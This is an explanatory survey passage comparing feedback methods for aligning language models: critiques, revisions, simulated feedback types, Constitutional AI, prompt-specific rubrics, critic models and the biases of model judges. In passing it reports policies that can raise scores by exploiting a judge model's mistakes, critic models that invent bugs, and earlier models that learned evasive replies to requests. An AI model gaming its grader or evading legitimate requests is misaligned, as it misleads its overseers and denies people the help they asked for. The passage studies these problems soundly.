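Researchers at Amazon tested whether critiques add anything once people have written better responses. Jin, Mehri and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language*, collected a critique and a revision for each of 1,000 responses. One version of their model learned to write the revision directly from the prompt. Another learned to write a first draft and then the revision, and a third learned to write a critique between the two.

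Crowdworkers preferred the version with critiques to the direct version 64.0% of the time, but to the version with drafts and no critiques only 54.0% of the time. Most of the benefit therefore came from drafting and revising. With at most 486 prompts, 54.0% is weak evidence that the critiques helped at all. All versions used the same number of records, but the critiques took extra time to collect, and the model takes longer to generate each answer when it also has to write critiques.

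Based on how well their model did with only 1,000 examples, Jin and colleagues conclude that models learn more easily from detailed critiques than from comparisons. Their experiments don't support this claim, because the researchers didn't train any model on comparisons.

In *Constructive Large Language Models Alignment with Diverse Feedback*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested critiques, rewrites and comparisons, all produced by GPT-3.5. For each of the same 30,000 prompts, GPT-3.5 criticised a small model's answer, rewrote it, and compared it with another model's answer. The small model also revised its answer using the critique. The researchers then converted all the feedback into pairs of better and worse answers and trained models on them with RLHF. On a scale of 1 to 5, GPT-4 gave the resulting models average scores of 3.77 for critiques, 3.80 for rewrites and 3.82 for comparisons,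 which is effectively a tie.

A mixture of feedback types scored 4.10 without using more prompts. It used critiques for the prompts the model found easiest, rewrites for those of medium difficulty and comparisons for the hardest. Almost all of the gain came from summaries, where the score rose from 3.29 with comparisons alone to 4.10, while scores for question answering and dialogue barely changed. Human evaluators also preferred the mixture's summaries (53.3% wins and 23.3% losses), but judged 78% of the dialogue pairs to be ties. Yu and colleagues didn't test a mixture that assigned feedback at random, so the benefit may come from the variety of feedback rather than from matching it to difficulty.

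CH-Wang and colleagues came closest to matching annotators' time across types of feedback, and their model trained on repaired passages beat the one trained on ordinary preferences by 169 Elo points. The extra training pairs that the repairs produced don't explain this result. When the researchers used only as many repair pairs as ordinary preferences, the lead fell by just 14 points, and with a single repair per response it was still 60 points. This is good evidence for combining marks with rewriting, at least for long answers from a small model.

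### Six kinds of feedback in simulation

Simulations can give every kind of feedback in equal amounts and with equal accuracy. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, used programs in place of annotators in ten control tasks, such as making a simulated robot walk. For each kind of feedback, they generated 10,000 items:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons of two stretches of behaviour
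- demonstrations by an expert program
- corrections, which replace a stretch of behaviour with a better one
- descriptions, which give an average reward to a group of similar situations and actions
- comparisons of two such groups.

The last two kinds generally produced the best policies, although demonstrations did better in a swimming task. Descriptions also held up better than ratings and comparisons when the researchers added errors. Ordinary comparisons were not consistently the best in any of these tests.

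However, an equal number of items doesn't mean equal effort. A demonstration requires an expert, and a person would struggle to state the average reward for a group of robot positions. Descriptions also had an advantage because each one scored a single moment, whereas comparisons and ratings covered up to 50 steps, and the reward model had to infer which steps mattered. The results are therefore stronger evidence that easier credit assignment helps than that descriptions people could realistically write would help.

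Averaging the reward models for all six kinds of feedback matched the best single kind in one task but did no better than the average single kind in another. Metz and colleagues also found that a reward model could closely match the true reward and still produce a poor policy, or match it badly and produce a good one. This is a reason for caution about experiments that test only reward models.

### Writing the standard instead of judging each response

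Many of these experiments already used programs or models to provide feedback. Someone still has to decide what counts as a good response, but a model can apply that standard to each response.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) was an early large-scale attempt to divide the work this way. It used about ten short principles on avoiding harm and no human labels for harmfulness. A model first answered prompts that people had designed to provoke harmful responses, then criticised its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and revised it, usually several times. After learning to imitate the final revisions, the model wrote pairs of answers, and a model judge chose the better one in each pair according to a principle. These choices, combined with human preferences about helpfulness, trained the reward model for reinforcement learning.

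Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than models trained on human harmlessness labels, at the same level of helpfulness. But Anthropic's earlier annotators had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, whereas in the new test the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. The older models were therefore marked down for evasiveness they had learned in training, so the result doesn't show that a model applies the same standard better than people do.

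With written principles, Bai and colleagues could change the standard by rewriting some instructions instead of collecting tens of thousands of new human labels. They also argue that anyone can read ten principles, whereas nobody can read that many labels and summarise what a model learns from them. They admit that they chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way and think a wider group should choose them in future. They also warn that automating supervision can obscure how decisions are made.

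### Scoring guides for individual prompts

A general principle such as "avoid harm" leaves a judge a lot of discretion. Rubrics written for individual prompts leave it less. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, based on a reference answer. A model judge checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the response meets:

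$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here *c*<sub>*j*</sub> is 1 if the response meets criterion *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The weight *w*<sub>*j*</sub> is 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake. A rubric for the Moon question might have four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
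| Explains that we see different amounts of the sunlit half | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the length of the cycle as about 29.5 days | 1.0 | No | No |
| Doesn't attribute the phases to the Earth's shadow | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Doesn't repeat itself | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | 1.9/3.2 = 0.59 | 2.2/3.2 = 0.69 |

This rubric penalises A for giving a false figure no more than it penalises B for omitting the length of the cycle. A developer who read the rubric could add a criterion that penalises false figures.

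Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score, which usually worked better than adding up scores for each criterion. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on about 3,500 medical prompts from HealthBench, for which physicians had written rubrics. The table shows the scores on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts.

| Training signal | Score |
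|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score, with no guidance | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubrics, with reference answers | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |

Rubrics written by a model with a reference answer did as well as those written by people. Rubrics the model wrote without a reference answer were little better than having the judge compare responses directly with the reference. Expert knowledge still mattered in this experiment, but experts could supply it as either a reference answer or a list of criteria.

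GPT-4o-mini both provided the rewards and scored the final answers, so the scores would have risen even if the policy had learned to exploit that model's mistakes. A separate experiment on science questions is less open to this objection because the test was multiple choice. Training with rubrics improved accuracy on that test by up to 7% relative to training on the judge's unguided scores, a much smaller gain than on the medical questions.

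Research in 2026 has extended the use of rubrics. One project got better results by combining rubrics for open-ended questions with automatic checks for questions with known answers than by using either alone, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). Other rubrics penalise bad mathematical reasoning that checking the final answer would miss. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) use feedback from subject-matter experts in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) exploits the gap between writing a good answer and recognising one, in tasks that no program can check.

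But people need to revise rubrics as well as write them. Meta's rubric for social harmony was flawed, for example, and Ye and Benton's rubrics for stories were short-lived.

### Critiques that people check

Models can also point out possible faults in a response, which reduces the work of searching for errors but still leaves people to judge each response. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), annotators who saw a model's critiques found more faults, including serious ones, and gave lower ratings as a result. They didn't take noticeably longer, and they edited only 15.3% of the model's critiques they used. The model had learned to write critiques from the same pool of annotators, so their earlier work made their later judgments more thorough.

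In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise code. Evaluators preferred these models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time for mistakes that occurred naturally in model-written code. The critic models caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that annotators had rated "flawless", mostly in tasks that didn't involve code.

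The critics sometimes invented bugs, which could mislead a reviewer into rejecting working code. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones, so human review in this task was useful mainly for removing the model's mistakes. That depends on whether reviewers can tell real errors from invented ones, which is easier when they can run code than when they have to judge medical advice.

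### How far model judges can replace people

The argument for replacing people with a model is strongest where the model is more thorough than the annotators a developer could afford. Developers can now get detailed comments on every response from a large model, as Song and colleagues did, so the cost of human comments no longer limits methods that learn from text.

Model judges can be biased by the order in which they see responses. Wang and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter judge on pairs of responses in both orders. The judge picked the better response 77.1% of the time when that response came first and 65.1% when it came second. It was right in both orders for only 62.6% of pairs. People have a similar bias, but the HelpSteer2-Preference annotators chose the second response only 5.1 percentage points more often than the first, and some of that gap may reflect real differences in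 quality. Judging each response separately avoids order bias.

A model judge can also exaggerate an improvement. Jin and colleagues had both GPT-4 and crowdworkers compare versions of their model. GPT-4 preferred the version with drafts to the direct version 68.8% of the time, while crowdworkers preferred it 58.5% of the time. Their results on the value of critiques were closer (56.9% and 54.0%), and crowdworkers were slightly more positive than GPT-4 when the model revised ChatGPT's answers. Because the gap varies, a developer can't correct for the judge by subtracting a fixed amount.

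These judges are much weaker than current models, so their error rates may no longer apply. Better judges don't remove the problem of shared errors, though. That problem also arises when a reward model learns from the judge that later tests it.

Wang and colleagues' best reward model scored 85.7 on RewardBench's hard comparisons, while a rival called Skywork scored 91.4. The two were within 2.2 points of each other on the questions with human labels. Skywork led by 10.8 to 19.2 points on those where GPT-4 had supplied the labels, probably because Skywork's training data included GPT-4's judgments.
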